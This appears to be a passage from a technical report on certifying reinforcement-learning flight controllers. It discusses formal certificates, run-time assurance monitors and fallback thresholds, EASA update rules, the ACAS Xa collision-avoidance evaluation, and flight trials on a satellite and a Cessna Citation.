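Formal verification is an attempt to prove a property for every state in a region, whereas tests and searches examine individual runs. Proofs about learned controllers often rely on a certificate, a function of the state whose values must satisfy certain conditions from one step to the next. Developers train the certificate as a second neural network, then use a separate program to check that the conditions hold for every state in the region.

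Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, prove that a system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state. Their certificate $V$ has to satisfy three conditions, with $\alpha > \beta$ and $d > 0$:

$$\begin{aligned} V(s) &\le \beta && \text{for every starting state} \\ V(s) &\ge \alpha && \text{for every unsafe state} \\ V(s) - V(f(s, \pi(s))) &\ge d && \text{for every state outside the goal with } V(s) \le \beta \end{aligned}$$

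Here $f$ gives the next state. The value of $V$ starts at $\beta$ or below and falls at every step, so it never reaches $\alpha$, and the system never becomes unsafe. Since $V$ has a lowest value, it can't keep falling forever, so the system eventually reaches the goal.

They applied this to a simulated 12-kilogram spacecraft that has to dock with another. The state has two position and two velocity variables, and the permitted speed decreases as the spacecraft approaches. The policy network has two layers of 20 neurons. If the checking program finds a state that breaks a rule, the developers add nearby states to the training data and retrain both networks. With a single certificate, they succeeded for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis, but did not succeed for 4 metres within the 12-hour limit. They then chained five policies and certificates, each leading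 the spacecraft into the region that the next one covers. The fastest run proved the property for starting positions up to 11 metres away in about 5.7 hours.

A verified certificate gives a much stronger guarantee than testing because it rules out every failure within the model. Before the verification work, the researchers had simulated several ordinary policies on 4,000 random trajectories each. A policy with two layers of 64 neurons was safe in all of them, which at best shows that its failure probability is below about 0.075%.

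But the proof treats a linear approximation of orbital motion as exact, with no noise, thruster delay or uncertainty in mass. It has a small margin for error because the certificate $V$ must fall by at least $d$ at each step, and the researchers set $d$ to $10^{-7}$. If $V$ changes by at most 1 for each metre of position, the proof is guaranteed to hold only for model errors of up to a tenth of a micrometre per step. The real margin could be much larger, since $V$ may fall faster than required in most places, but the proof does not establish that. An applicant could require a larger $d$ and compare it with a measured limit on the simulator's one-step error. This would connect the proof to the aircraft, but the certificate would be harder to find.

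Reward martingales allow for randomness. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Control Systems using Reward Martingales*, use them to bound a policy's expected total reward when its sensor readings contain noise from a known distribution. For a lower bound, they need a function $h$ such that in every state before the end of the episode

$$r(s) + \mathbb{E}\left[h(s')\right] \ge h(s)$$

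where $r(s)$ is the reward for the present step and $s'$ the next state. Suppose that each step costs 1 point and that noise sometimes sends a robot the wrong way, but its distance $D$ to the goal still falls by half a metre per step on average. The function $h = -2D$ then satisfies the condition. A robot that starts 10 metres away has an expected total of at least −20, which means that it needs at most 20 steps on average. Reversing the inequality gives an upper bound. A further theorem limits the probability that the total falls far outside these bounds, which is closer to what a safety case needs than an average.

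Zhi and colleagues tested the method on four standard control problems with two or four state variables, and the bounds closely enclosed the simulated results. Checking an upper bound took about 9 to 17 times as long for a pole on a cart, which has four variables, as for one of the two-variable problems. The noise levels and networks also differed, so the comparison is rough, but the trend is a problem for the attitude controller, which has ten variables. The theory also assumes that the system dynamics are known and deterministic, so the sensors are the only source of uncertainty, as in the reactor study.

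### Departures that nobody has parameterised

Nearly all of these analyses would fail to detect the missing actuator delay. A tolerance search varies only the parameters it is given, so a search over mass and elevator strength would never try a delay. Domain randomisation during training has the same restriction. A reward martingale for noisy sensors assumes that the actuators respond as modelled, and so does a certificate for a spacecraft with instant thrusters.

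Once engineers have thought of the delay, they can easily include it in a tolerance search, but it is hard to include in a formal proof because a delay of five steps makes the next state depend on the last five commands. For three control surfaces, this adds 15 variables to the attitude controller's existing ten, whereas the proofs above handled four.

The worst-case bound on total variation covers even unidentified differences between the simulator and the aircraft, because $\varepsilon$ includes every difference. A list of known errors is therefore not enough to establish $\varepsilon$. Real trials are the only direct evidence about effects missing from the list, and a trial can reveal only effects that occur during it.

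## Detecting unmodelled conditions in operation

When an applicant cannot show in advance that a policy tolerates a departure from its simulated conditions, the aircraft needs a run-time monitor, a separate function that checks in flight whether the certified conditions still hold. If they don't, a simpler fallback controller takes over. Engineers call this arrangement run-time assurance, and ASTM International publishes a standard practice for it in aircraft, F3269.

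### What a monitor can check

A monitor can check whether the state is inside the declared range, whether the latest transition matches a model's prediction, or whether the policy's proposed action is safe.

| Check | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Declared limits for the measured variables | Wrong responses at ordinary speeds and attitudes |
| Transition | A model that predicts the next state | Errors hidden by sensor noise and gusts |
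| Action | Forbidden actions, or a model of what each action does | Actions that are safe only in the model |

Suppose the real actuators have the 0.1-second delay that the simulator left out, and the delay makes the aircraft oscillate. The range check passes at first because the oscillation begins at ordinary attitudes. An action check that uses the same faulty model also passes the commands that drive the oscillation. The transition check can detect the fault early because the aircraft responds later than the model predicts. This works only while the commands are changing, since a constant command has the same effect whether or not it arrives late.

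Ribeiro and colleagues spread such safeguards over several sets of requirements. At Level B, the applicant needs safeguards that recognise when the vehicle no longer performs as expected. Once they do, the policy may not operate the vehicle. This transition check covers only the vehicle, so a simulator with the wrong turbulence would fall under a vaguer requirement for protection against rare events. Level A adds safeguards against undesirable actions, with defined contingency plans, and safeguards that predict hazards and departures from the tested range. The Level B rule for a degraded vehicle still applies at Level A, although Level A mentions only "limiting" the policy's control, which sounds milder. The proposal sets no maximum detection time or false-alarm rate and does not require evidence that the fallback works.

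In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA asks applicants to monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution, whether outputs stay within specified performance limits, and whether the system's confidence in its outputs is high enough. EASA considers range limits fairly simple to monitor when there are few inputs (the attitude controller has ten) and much harder with images. None of these objectives requires comparing the aircraft's response with a prediction. A policy trained without the delay would receive familiar inputs as the oscillation began, so its confidence could be high and a confidence monitor could miss the problem.

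Out-of-distribution detection tries to recognise inputs unlike the training data, which extends the range check to inputs without simple limits. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews its use in safety assurance. The Safety-Critical Systems Club reworded one of its assurance objectives to accommodate reinforcement learning. The objective now requires systems to tolerate operational inputs inconsistent with their training inputs, where the earlier version referred to training, test and verification data. An applicant could presumably meet it with a policy that copes with such inputs or a monitor that detects them and hands over control.

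### A monitor derived from a proof

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer make the action check depend on the transition check. They start with a vehicle model and a computer-checked proof that a set of permitted actions keeps the vehicle safe. The proof usually allows several actions, and reinforcement learning looks for the most efficient one. The ModelPlex method converts the verified model into two formulas to evaluate during operation. The controller monitor, $CM(a, s)$, is true if the model permits action $a$ in state $s$. The model monitor, $MM(s, a, s')$, is true if the observed change from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$ is consistent with the model.

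In their simplest example, a car on a straight road either coasts or accelerates at a fixed rate $A$. If it accelerates for a time $t$ from position $p$ and speed $v$, the model monitor requires

$$v' = v + At, \qquad p' = p + vt + \tfrac{1}{2}At^2$$

A car that starts at 10 metres per second and accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second should travel 5.25 metres. If it travels only 5.1 metres, the model has failed, even though nothing dangerous has happened yet.

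At each step, the algorithm checks the previous transition before it chooses the next action:

$$a_t \in \begin{cases} \{a \in A_{\text{all}} : CM(a, s_t)\} & \text{if } MM(s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t) \\ A_{\text{all}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $A_{\text{all}}$ contains every action the vehicle can take. Fulton and Platzer prove that as long as the environment behaves as modelled, every state the vehicle reaches is safe, even during training and whatever the learning algorithm.

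Once the model monitor returns false, the controller may choose any action, including unverified ones. The list of safe actions came from a model that has just turned out to be wrong, so it might exclude the one action that would help. No guarantee applies from that point. A variant of the method rewards the algorithm for reducing the distance between the current state and the modelled ones, so it learns to return to states where the proof applies.

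Fulton and Platzer tested this on a simulated cruise control that follows another car. The proof allows the follower to approach the car ahead only if it would still have enough room afterwards to stop approaching. In some tests, they made the simulation depart from the model by shortening the gap by 2 units with 5% probability. The table gives the outcomes from 12,848 starting states after 100,000 training steps.

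| Environment | Learning method | Crashed | Fell too far behind | Kept a steady distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With disturbances | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With disturbances | Ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors prevented nearly all the crashes, but the follower lost the lead car from 96% of the starting states. Fulton and Platzer's claim that their method fell behind less often than ordinary learning contradicts their own figures. The ordinary policy was also a weak baseline, since it crashed from four in five starting states. Steering back towards modelled states made little difference. With disturbances at 50% probability, it reduced crashes from 41 to 34, which could be chance.

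The model monitor checks a transition only after it happens. If the gap between two cars is 1 unit and a disturbance shortens it by 2, the cars collide before the monitor can respond. Letting the controller choose its actions freely is also a problem for a certified aircraft, because an authority would hardly accept unverified experiments with passengers on board. An applicant would more likely use a fixed fallback, and Fulton and Platzer report that their theorem extends to a finished policy if it has a fallback known to be safe.

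### Thresholds and the time left to recover

The car's monitor requires exact equality, so even slight sensor noise would trigger it. An applicant has to allow some margin, and its size determines how often the monitor raises false alarms and how quickly it detects a real fault.

Suppose the attitude controller's monitor predicts the roll rate one step ahead and subtracts the prediction $\hat{\omega}$ from the measured value $\omega$:

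$$r_t = \omega_t - \hat{\omega}_t$$

In modelled conditions, this residual averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees per second. We assume for now that successive residuals are independent and normally distributed. The aircraft is in a steady turn, banked at 30 degrees, when ice breaks off one wing. This creates a rolling moment that was not in the simulator, and the aircraft begins to roll further into the turn with an acceleration of 10 degrees per second squared. This shifts each residual by 0.2 degrees per second.

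If nothing corrects the roll, the bank angle passes 60 degrees after 2.4 seconds. The monitor has less time than that, because the fallback must also stop the roll. Let it produce an opposing acceleration of 20, which leaves a net 10 against the motion. If it takes over after $t$ seconds, the largest bank angle in degrees is

$$30 + 5t^2 + \frac{(10t)^2}{2 \cdot 10} = 30 + 10t^2$$

It therefore has to take over within 1.7 seconds. If the handover takes 0.2 seconds, the monitor has 1.5 seconds to detect the fault.

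| Alarm when | False alarms per hour | Time to detect 99% of such faults |
|---|---|---|
| One residual exceeds 0.3 degrees per second | 486 | 0.5 seconds |
| One residual exceeds 0.4 | 11 | 4 seconds |
| One residual exceeds 0.5 | 0.1 | 68 seconds |
| The average of a block of 16 exceeds 0.125 | 0.006 | 0.6 seconds |

With single residuals, no threshold in the table gives both a tolerable false-alarm rate and a fast enough response. Averaging 16 of them cuts the noise to a quarter and leaves the shift unchanged. The fallback then takes over after about 0.8 seconds, and the bank angle peaks at 36 degrees. A pilot could not easily serve as the fallback here, because there are only 1.1 seconds between the alarm and the last moment for recovery.

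Smaller faults are harder to detect in time. A rolling moment a quarter as strong takes twice as long to bank the aircraft to 60 degrees, but the monitor needs 16 times as many residuals to detect it with the same certainty. Collecting them would take 5.1 seconds, by which time an uncorrected bank would have passed 60 degrees. The policy would probably correct such a small moment by itself. The monitor measures how far the aircraft departs from the model, which is only loosely related to danger, so it can also raise an alarm while the policy is controlling the aircraft well.

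The independence assumption is also optimistic, because real gusts last longer than a fiftieth of a second and so affect consecutive residuals. In the extreme case where all 16 residuals in a block are identical, averaging removes no noise, and the last rule in the table would give about 2,400 false alarms an hour. Engineers should therefore set the threshold with flight data. If they took the spread of the residuals from the training simulator, errors in the simulator would carry over to the false-alarm rate.

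A transition check can work without a list of faults, since ice, delays and loose linkages can all produce residuals, but measuring how well it works requires one. Suppose conditions the policy can't survive occur once in 10,000 flight hours. A monitor that triggers a successful recovery in 99% of them leaves one unrecovered case in a million hours. Reducing this to one in a billion would take a success rate of 99.999%, and showing that with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 test cases without a miss. The testers would have to invent those cases, so the result would apply only to faults someone had thought of.

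### Choosing a fallback that suits the fault

A fallback designed with the same faulty simulator may fail for the same reason as the policy. In the simplified pitch controller, a fallback with a gain of 20 per second would, like the policy, oscillate with the unmodelled delay of 0.1 seconds. A gain of 2 stays stable up to a delay of 0.79 seconds but resists gusts poorly. In the earlier example, gusts pushed the pitch error two and a half times as far with a gain of 2 as with a gain of 5. If severe turbulence triggered the handover, the fallback with a gain of 2 would make things worse.

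A residual shows that the model is wrong but not why, so the monitor may be unable to select the right fallback. An applicant could add tests that distinguish likely causes, which would make detection slower, or choose one fallback that works moderately well for all of them.

A simple fallback controller can be less robust than the network it replaces. In Neumark's tests, the hand-tuned linear controller failed when the elevator was slow, but the two networks did not, so switching to that controller would have turned a manageable fault into a serious one. The applicant therefore has to test the fallback under every departure meant to trigger it, starting from the states the aircraft will be in at handover.

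False alarms add risk because each one triggers a handover, which can fail. At one false alarm per 155 hours, the rate in the last row of the table, fewer than one in about 6.5 million handovers can fail if this risk is to stay below one in a billion per hour.

### What changes with service data

EASA asks applicants to record enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs during a deviation and, as far as possible, before it. For a learned controller, this record contains transitions, which engineers can replay in the simulator to find the simulator's errors. After a handover, the recording shows how the aircraft responded to the fallback's commands. Engineers can still use this to correct the simulator, but they can't determine from it whether the policy would have recovered.

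Applicants must also define in advance the metrics, thresholds and evaluation periods for checking that their design assumptions still hold. EASA suggests that authorities ask about data drift and unexpected behaviour in service. A few real cases could easily go unnoticed among many false alarms. With one false alarm per 155 hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year would produce about 19,000 false alarms a year.

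Once engineers have corrected the simulator, they can retrain the policy. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish four kinds of update, from largest to smallest: changing the core of the application (such as using a new algorithm or new inputs), transferring knowledge from elsewhere, retraining in a way that alters actions in known states, and extending training to new situations without altering old behaviour.

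| Level | Requirement after an update |
|---|---|
| D | A declaration that the update will not hinder existing functions |
| C | Extensive robustness tests over the expected range of operations |
| B | New certification after retraining; separate certification of an extension if existing functions do not change |
| A | New certification after any change |

The exception at Level B is difficult to use with a single neural network, because training it on new situations can change its actions in old ones. A manufacturer could leave the approved network untouched, train a second one for the new conditions, and use a range check to switch between them. Behaviour inside the old range would then stay the same, but the manufacturer would also have to justify the switch.

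At Level A, the rule could discourage repairs. A manufacturer that finds a modest error in its simulator might restrict the aircraft's operation rather than certify a better policy from scratch. The rules also cover only changes to the learned model. If service data show that the simulator had the wrong actuator delay and the manufacturer doesn't change the policy, the rules don't require a new approval, even though the original evidence has lost much of its value.

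Existing airworthiness rules partly fill that gap. EASA explains in Issue 02 that approval holders must already collect and analyse service data, and investigate and report potentially unsafe conditions. This process can end in an airworthiness directive, a mandatory order to correct the problem. EASA also proposes updating the initial safety analysis with service data to check that the aircraft still meets its safety objectives. A policy could therefore lose its justification and require action even if it has not changed.

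Issue 02 also lists which learning-assurance objectives apply again when someone reuses an approved component with a new installation, application, development environment or onboard computing platform. A policy retrained in a corrected simulator doesn't clearly fall into any of these categories. The aircraft, its task and its ODD may be unchanged, but the training data are new. EASA expects new data collection only for a new installation or application, so an applicant who classed the retraining as a change of development environment could skip the data objectives that matter most here. Until EASA settles the final text of Proposed Issue 03, applicants planning to retrain would do best to agree first with the agency on which objectives to repeat.

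## Policies computed in simulation and used on real vehicles

The nearest standardised precedent for a certified policy computed in simulation is ACAS X, a family of systems that warn pilots about approaching aircraft and advise them how to avoid a collision. Its policy comes from dynamic programming, a method related to but distinct from reinforcement learning. Its developers and, later, European evaluators tested it on simulated encounters derived from radar recordings. Learned controllers have also flown on a satellite, a business jet, stratospheric balloons and other vehicles, but with much less evidence about how well the simulator matched reality.

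### Computing the ACAS X policy

Large transport aircraft in the United States and many other countries must carry a collision-avoidance system. For decades this has been TCAS, whose developers wrote its rules by hand. According to *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018), the FAA started ACAS X to reduce collision risk and unnecessary alerts.

The version for large aircraft, ACAS Xa, advises only on vertical speed. According to *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), the advice comes from a table of scores. Each entry corresponds to a state of the encounter, described by quantities such as the difference in altitude, the two vertical rates and the time until the aircraft are closest. The entry contains a score for each of 16 advisories and one for issuing none. In flight, the system interpolates between neighbouring entries and, subject to some further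 rules, picks the action with the highest score.

Engineers fill in the table by working backwards from the closest approach, when it is clear whether the aircraft have nearly collided. The score of an action one step earlier is its immediate reward plus the average of the best scores available afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Suppose a near-collision scores −1 and an alert scores −0.01. If the chance of a near-collision in the model is 0.5% without an alert and 0.1% with one, the expected score is −0.005 for staying silent and −0.011 for alerting, so the system stays silent. If the chances are 3% and 0.5%, the expected scores are −0.03 and −0.015, so the system alerts. If the model uses the first pair of chances but the second pair is correct, the system will therefore stay silent when it should alert.

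Reinforcement learning would estimate the same scores from simulated episodes, without needing explicit transition probabilities or visiting every state. Dynamic programming needs explicit probabilities and a table small enough to fill, which rules it out for the ten-variable attitude controller. But because it fills the whole table, there is no risk of exploring too little in training, and an assessor can look up any entry. ACAS Xa could therefore come much closer than a neural network to the full analysis of states and actions that Ribeiro and colleagues require at Level B. However, its scores are optimal only for $\hat{P}$.

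### From radar recordings to encounter models

Near-collisions are too rare to test a collision avoidance system on recordings of them alone, so developers use encounter models, which describe statistically how aircraft move when close to each other. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) explains how engineers built recent American models from nine months of radar tracks covering much of the continental United States.

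They search the raw tracks for pairs of aircraft that came close and extract the relevant variables from each pair. They use these to learn the structure and probabilities of a Bayesian network, in which each variable's probabilities depend on a few of the others. A starting situation drawn from the network might have one aircraft level at 11,000 feet and another climbing towards it. A dynamic version of the network then moves both forward in time, and engineers can repeat this to generate as many encounters as they need. Werner and colleagues had to leave most distributions in their table of operating conditions blank, and such a model could supply many of them from an independent source.

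The two aircraft can't always be modeled independently. If an air traffic controller stops one aircraft's climb at 10,000 feet because another is at 11,000, their flight paths are related. A model that drew the paths independently would include too many climbs through the other aircraft's altitude, and developers who relied on it would probably make the system alert too often. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) used several encounter sets, including one from an MIT Lincoln Laboratory model that captures this effect of air traffic control. The paper describes these sets as generally accepted standards for measuring the performance of collision-avoidance systems.

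Testing on an encounter model checks the optimisation by exposing the table to traffic that the simpler optimisation model does not reproduce. The check weakens with repeated use, because a good result may partly reflect adjustments made to suit the familiar encounters. The ACAS X developers spent more than a year adjusting models and costs, recomputing the table and testing it again. Radar data also describe only the aircraft that were flying at the time, and *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* warns that there may be too few data to model encounters with new types.

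### Stress tests, flight tests and a standard

Random encounters show how often a system fails but may produce few failures to study. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement-learning program controls the random parts of the simulation, such as the pilots' manoeuvres. It looks for the most likely sequence of disturbances $x_1, \dots, x_T$ that ends in a near mid-air collision:

$$\max_{x_1,\dots,x_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t) \quad \text{such that the encounter ends in a near mid-air collision}$$

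If one failure needs a sensor error with a one-in-a-million probability and another needs three ordinary manoeuvres with a one-in-ten probability each, the search should return the second, which is a thousand times more likely. The weaknesses it finds are plausible only in the sense that they are likely under $p$, which again comes from a model.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* reports that, in large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by 17% to 54% compared with TCAS. RTCA, an American body that writes standards for aviation electronics, accepted ACAS X as the next collision-avoidance standard on 20 September 2018.

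The FAA had begun flying prototypes in 2013. Flight tests work well for checking the assumptions that a fast simulation requires, such as how well the equipment tracks another aircraft and how quickly crews respond, but poorly for measuring risk. If TCAS failed to resolve 5% of dangerous encounters and ACAS X failed to resolve 4%, testers would have to stage about 6,700 encounters with each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The figures for collision risk therefore had to come from simulation, and the radar data were the main link between those figures and real traffic.

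### A new evaluation on European traffic

European bodies evaluated ACAS Xa themselves rather than relying on its acceptance in the United States. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the European research programme on air traffic management, set up its own acceptability framework and simulated a version called Run 15 on the equivalent of several years of radar data. EUROCONTROL evaluated a later revision, change proposal 1, more fully to support EASA's own validation. The *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (EUROCONTROL, 2022) describes this work.

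EUROCONTROL adapted the Lincoln Laboratory model using more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data, mostly from 2015 and 2016. Six air navigation service providers supplied the recordings. EUROCONTROL added variables, such as aircraft class and whether the aircraft was under air traffic control, and changed how the existing variables were divided into ranges.

EUROCONTROL also had to correct the recordings for the effects of TCAS, the system pilots were already using in 2015. Some recorded aircraft had climbed or descended in response to its advisories, so an encounter model built from their paths would include avoidance manoeuvres before the system under test had done anything. Where a radio message showed that TCAS had issued an advisory, EUROCONTROL removed the advisory's effect from the path. This is again the problem of policy-dependent states, because the old policy had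 influenced the data meant for judging the new one.

Analysts checked whether the generated encounters were operationally realistic and statistically similar to real ones. Egis Avia in France and Lincoln Laboratory examined samples with their own simulators. EUROCONTROL then ran ACAS Xa and TCAS on the same encounters, which represented about 30 billion flight hours.

| Measure | ACAS Xa compared with TCAS |
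|---|---|
| Safety when pilots follow the advisories | 16% to 24% better |
| Safety when one pilot does not | About 47% better |
| Total number of advisories | About 60% fewer |
| Safety between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft have a system | Slightly worse |
| Very close encounters that trigger an advisory | 85%, against 97% |
| Encounters with an unequipped aircraft in which the crew got less than five seconds' notice of an advisory | 104, against 71 |

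The European gain when pilots follow the advice is near the bottom of the American range of 17% to 54%. The versions and encounter sets differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but an authority that had adopted the best American figure would have expected too large a gain. In one altitude band, the older system was better. EUROCONTROL considered this acceptable because the loss was at most about a tenth of the overall gain, and ACAS Xa did better in that band when one pilot ignored the advice. The close encounters without an advisory all involved aircraft converging very slowly, and the simulations showed no harm to safety from the missing alerts.

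The evaluation led to practical changes but not to a separate European table. EUROCONTROL recommended accepting ACAS Xa, revising the technical standard to include all accepted change proposals, monitoring the system in service, and warning pilots during training that some very close encounters produce no advisory. EASA proposed the necessary change to European rules in *Introduction of ACAS Xa for operations in the single European sky*. A EUROCONTROL guide now lists both ACAS Xa and the latest TCAS as meeting the European mandate.

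The 30 billion simulated hours are about 2,500 times the radar hours used to fit the model. An error in the fitted model would appear in all the simulated hours, and an error in the structure adopted from the Lincoln Laboratory model could affect both the American and European results. EUROCONTROL recommended monitoring in service partly because it did not explicitly model future operations.

An attitude controller could follow only part of the process used for ACAS Xa. Another aircraft's path depends little on ACAS Xa until the system issues an advisory, so radar recordings made without it remain useful. An attitude controller, by contrast, affects every state it encounters from the first fiftieth of a second. ACAS Xa also leaves the flying to a pilot, who can ignore bad advice, and millions of hours of relevant recordings existed before it was designed.

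### A satellite controller trained on the ground

The most detailed recent comparison of a learned controller in simulation and in service involves a satellite in orbit. In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at the University of Würzburg to turn InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite, to a commanded orientation. The satellite has three motor-driven flywheels, called reaction wheels. When a wheel speeds up in one direction, the satellite turns in the other.

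The simulator combined manufacturers' specifications, computer drawings and measurements of the parts. Every second, the policy received the present and previous states and its last action, so it could infer how the satellite was responding. The final round of training lasted a billion steps, equivalent to about 32 years of flight. During training, Djebko and colleagues varied several quantities:

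| Quantity | Variation in training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to rotation about each axis | ±15% | Drawings and telemetry, which agreed to within 2.5% |
| Sensor offset | New value for each episode | Tests in a vacuum chamber, widened by 20% |
| Sensor noise | New value at each step | The same tests, also widened by 20% |
| Error in cancelling the satellite's own magnetism | Up to ±25% per axis | Allowance for uncertainty in orbit |
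| Initial rotation | Up to 5 degrees per second per axis | Added for robustness |

The policy trained only in simulation, but the simulator drew on flight data. After the satellite launched in January 2025, the team used its telemetry to refine the model and recalibrate the sensors. The satellite's magnetism was stronger than expected, and the team estimated it from how the satellite turned in the Earth's magnetic field.

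The largest mismatch was in the wheels, which behaved in ways the simulator did not model. Below about 350 revolutions per minute (rpm), their measured speeds could jump by more than 150 rpm, and a wheel near standstill sometimes did not respond to commands for several seconds. Each wheel could also remain unresponsive for up to about 20 seconds after being switched on, with a different delay each time.

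Djebko and colleagues knew before launch that the wheels were unreliable at low speeds. Their original policy used electromagnets to keep the wheels out of that range, but this took more than 2,000 seconds, and radio contact lasted at most 12 minutes per pass. So they flew only the part of the policy that controlled the wheels, after retraining it with the wheels starting at rest. The retrained policy therefore had to operate at low wheel speeds, where the team knew the simulator was wrong. They could have modelled the faults from flight data but chose not to, because they wanted to see whether the policy would cope with them. A certification applicant should normally correct a known fault instead.

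On 17 December 2025, the policy performed seven manoeuvres in a row, the last six with the same commanded rotation. Djebko and colleagues counted a manoeuvre as settled when the error on all three axes stayed below 1 degree for at least 15 seconds.

| Manoeuvre | Settling time in simulation | Settling time in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 s | 44 s |
| 2 | 38 s | 92 s |
| 3 | 38 s | 66 s |
| 4 | 36 s | 44 s |
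| 5 | 38 s | 96 s |
| 6 | 38 s | 74 s |
| 7 | 36 s | 44 s |

All seven manoeuvres settled, as did all six in another series with more varied rotations. But settling took almost twice as long in orbit as in simulation, and the simulator predicted the spread even less accurately. It gave nearly identical times for the six repeated manoeuvres, while the real times ranged from 44 to 96 seconds. Whether the transfer succeeded depends on the requirement. Under a requirement to settle within 60 seconds, the policy would have passed all seven manoeuvres in simulation and failed four in orbit.

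Djebko and colleagues judged the policy mainly on its accuracy after settling, because unmodelled disturbances and actuator behaviour strongly affect the earlier part of a manoeuvre. This is a sensible way to measure pointing accuracy, but it leaves out the part of the flight that is most informative about the reality gap, since a certification authority would want to know about those unmodelled effects.

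The accuracy figures are also limited because the satellite had no precise outside reference, such as a star tracker, so the team calculated its attitude by integrating the gyroscope readings. A remaining gyroscope error of 0.01 degrees per second would turn the satellite by one degree in 100 seconds without appearing in the results. The trial therefore shows that the policy controls the measured attitude well, but not that it points the satellite accurately.

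The satellite's existing controller met the 1-degree criterion in only three of the seven repeated manoeuvres and two of the six varied ones. Its designers had not aimed for such accuracy, because the original mission's strictest pointing requirement was 17 degrees. Djebko and colleagues present its results as a reference rather than a fair comparison.

The main safeguard was a separate monitor called the Safety Cage, which would switch off the policy if the satellite turned faster than 20 degrees per second about any axis or exceeded other limits, such as those on wheel speed. Operators also restricted each unsupervised experiment to 15 minutes. The monitor never intervened. Its fallback was unusually simple, because InnoCube can tumble with its actuators off and still collect enough solar power. An aircraft has no equally safe fallback. A wheel that fails to respond for 20 seconds only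 delays a satellite, but an elevator that fails to respond for that long could cause an aircraft to crash.

*Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026) reviews the other orbital trials. On OPS-SAT, a European Space Agency satellite, a team tested the software connections and sent wheel commands in orbit, but did not test a learned policy responding to the satellite's motion. A learned policy did control Astrobee, a free-flying robot aboard the International Space Station. The review notes that two papers describe this same demonstration, so counting papers would overstate the number of trials.

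### A Cessna controller that learned in flight

In the best-documented trials on a crewed aeroplane, the controller learned in flight, so no policy had to be transferred from simulation. *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of such a controller on the Cessna Citation II that TU Delft operates with the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The controller began each trial with no model of the aircraft and no trained policy. The researchers still used a simulator to choose the learning settings and decide whether the controller was ready to fly.

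For the first 20 to 25 seconds, the software moved the control surfaces in a fixed pattern and estimated how the aircraft responded. It represented a small change in the aircraft's state as

$$\Delta x_{t+1} \approx F_t\,\Delta x_t + G_t\,\Delta u_t$$

where $\Delta u_t$ is the change in the control surfaces, $F_t$ describes how the motion continues by itself and $G_t$ describes the effect of the surfaces. The learning algorithm used these estimates to find commands that would follow a desired pitch or roll rate with little control effort. If $G_t$ has the wrong sign, the controller pushes the aircraft the wrong way.

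Before the flights, the team tested the controller in a detailed nonlinear simulator of the Citation. *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes how they varied the aerodynamic coefficients by 10%, the moments of inertia by 5% to 10% and the centre of gravity by 3 to 5 centimetres. They used a genetic algorithm to search for the combination with the largest tracking error, then adjusted the learning settings for that case. They also ran the software with a real-time aircraft model and checked it on the real aircraft on the ground.

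Flight tests in November 2022 and August 2023 included 21 trials, five of which failed. In two pitch trials, the estimated model had the wrong signs, and the report lists inverted commands for one of them. The three failed roll trials involved an oscillation and two departures from level flight. The simulated tests had varied the size of the aircraft's responses by modest percentages, but these failures arose when the learning process misjudged the responses in flight. Robustness over the simulated parameter ranges had not shown that the estimates would converge when computed from real sensor data.

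All five failures occurred in the first ten trials, in which the controller learned in separate phases and then stopped. The remaining 11 trials, in which it kept learning throughout, all met their objective. This is encouraging for continuous learning, but the team had also used the earlier trials to improve the test signals and the length of the learning phases, so the better results may not be due to continuous learning alone.

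The later trials tested the controller with the undercarriage lowered and at two flap settings. It followed the roll commands in each case but oscillated slightly when the flaps were extended to 40 degrees. These trials tested adaptation to real changes in the aircraft, although the pilots made each change and stabilised the aircraft before the learning began. The trials did not test the engine-failure requirement, which the team had listed because it wants to use the controller after faults. They also did not test three other listed requirements, which covered turbulence and wind, response quality, and handling.

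With pilots on board, the team could take risks that would be unacceptable on an uncrewed airliner. The team agreed on the airspace beforehand, limited the length of each trial and controlled only one axis at a time. Engineers could watch important data during the flight. The aircraft's experimental electronic controls had already been certified, but that certification did not cover the learning controller.

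A policy that learns in flight has no simulated $\hat{P}$ to exploit, but the authority would have to approve a learning process instead of a finished policy. Neumark trained frozen policies for the same aircraft in simulation but did not test them in flight.

### Balloons, a small drone and a fighter aircraft

Loon's balloons provided far more flight time. Loon, an Alphabet company that closed in 2021, used stratospheric balloons to provide internet access. A balloon could steer only by rising or sinking into a different wind. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) describes a policy trained on tens of millions of simulated flight hours. The simulator added random variation to historical winds because weather forecasts are inaccurate and a balloon measures the wind only along its own path.

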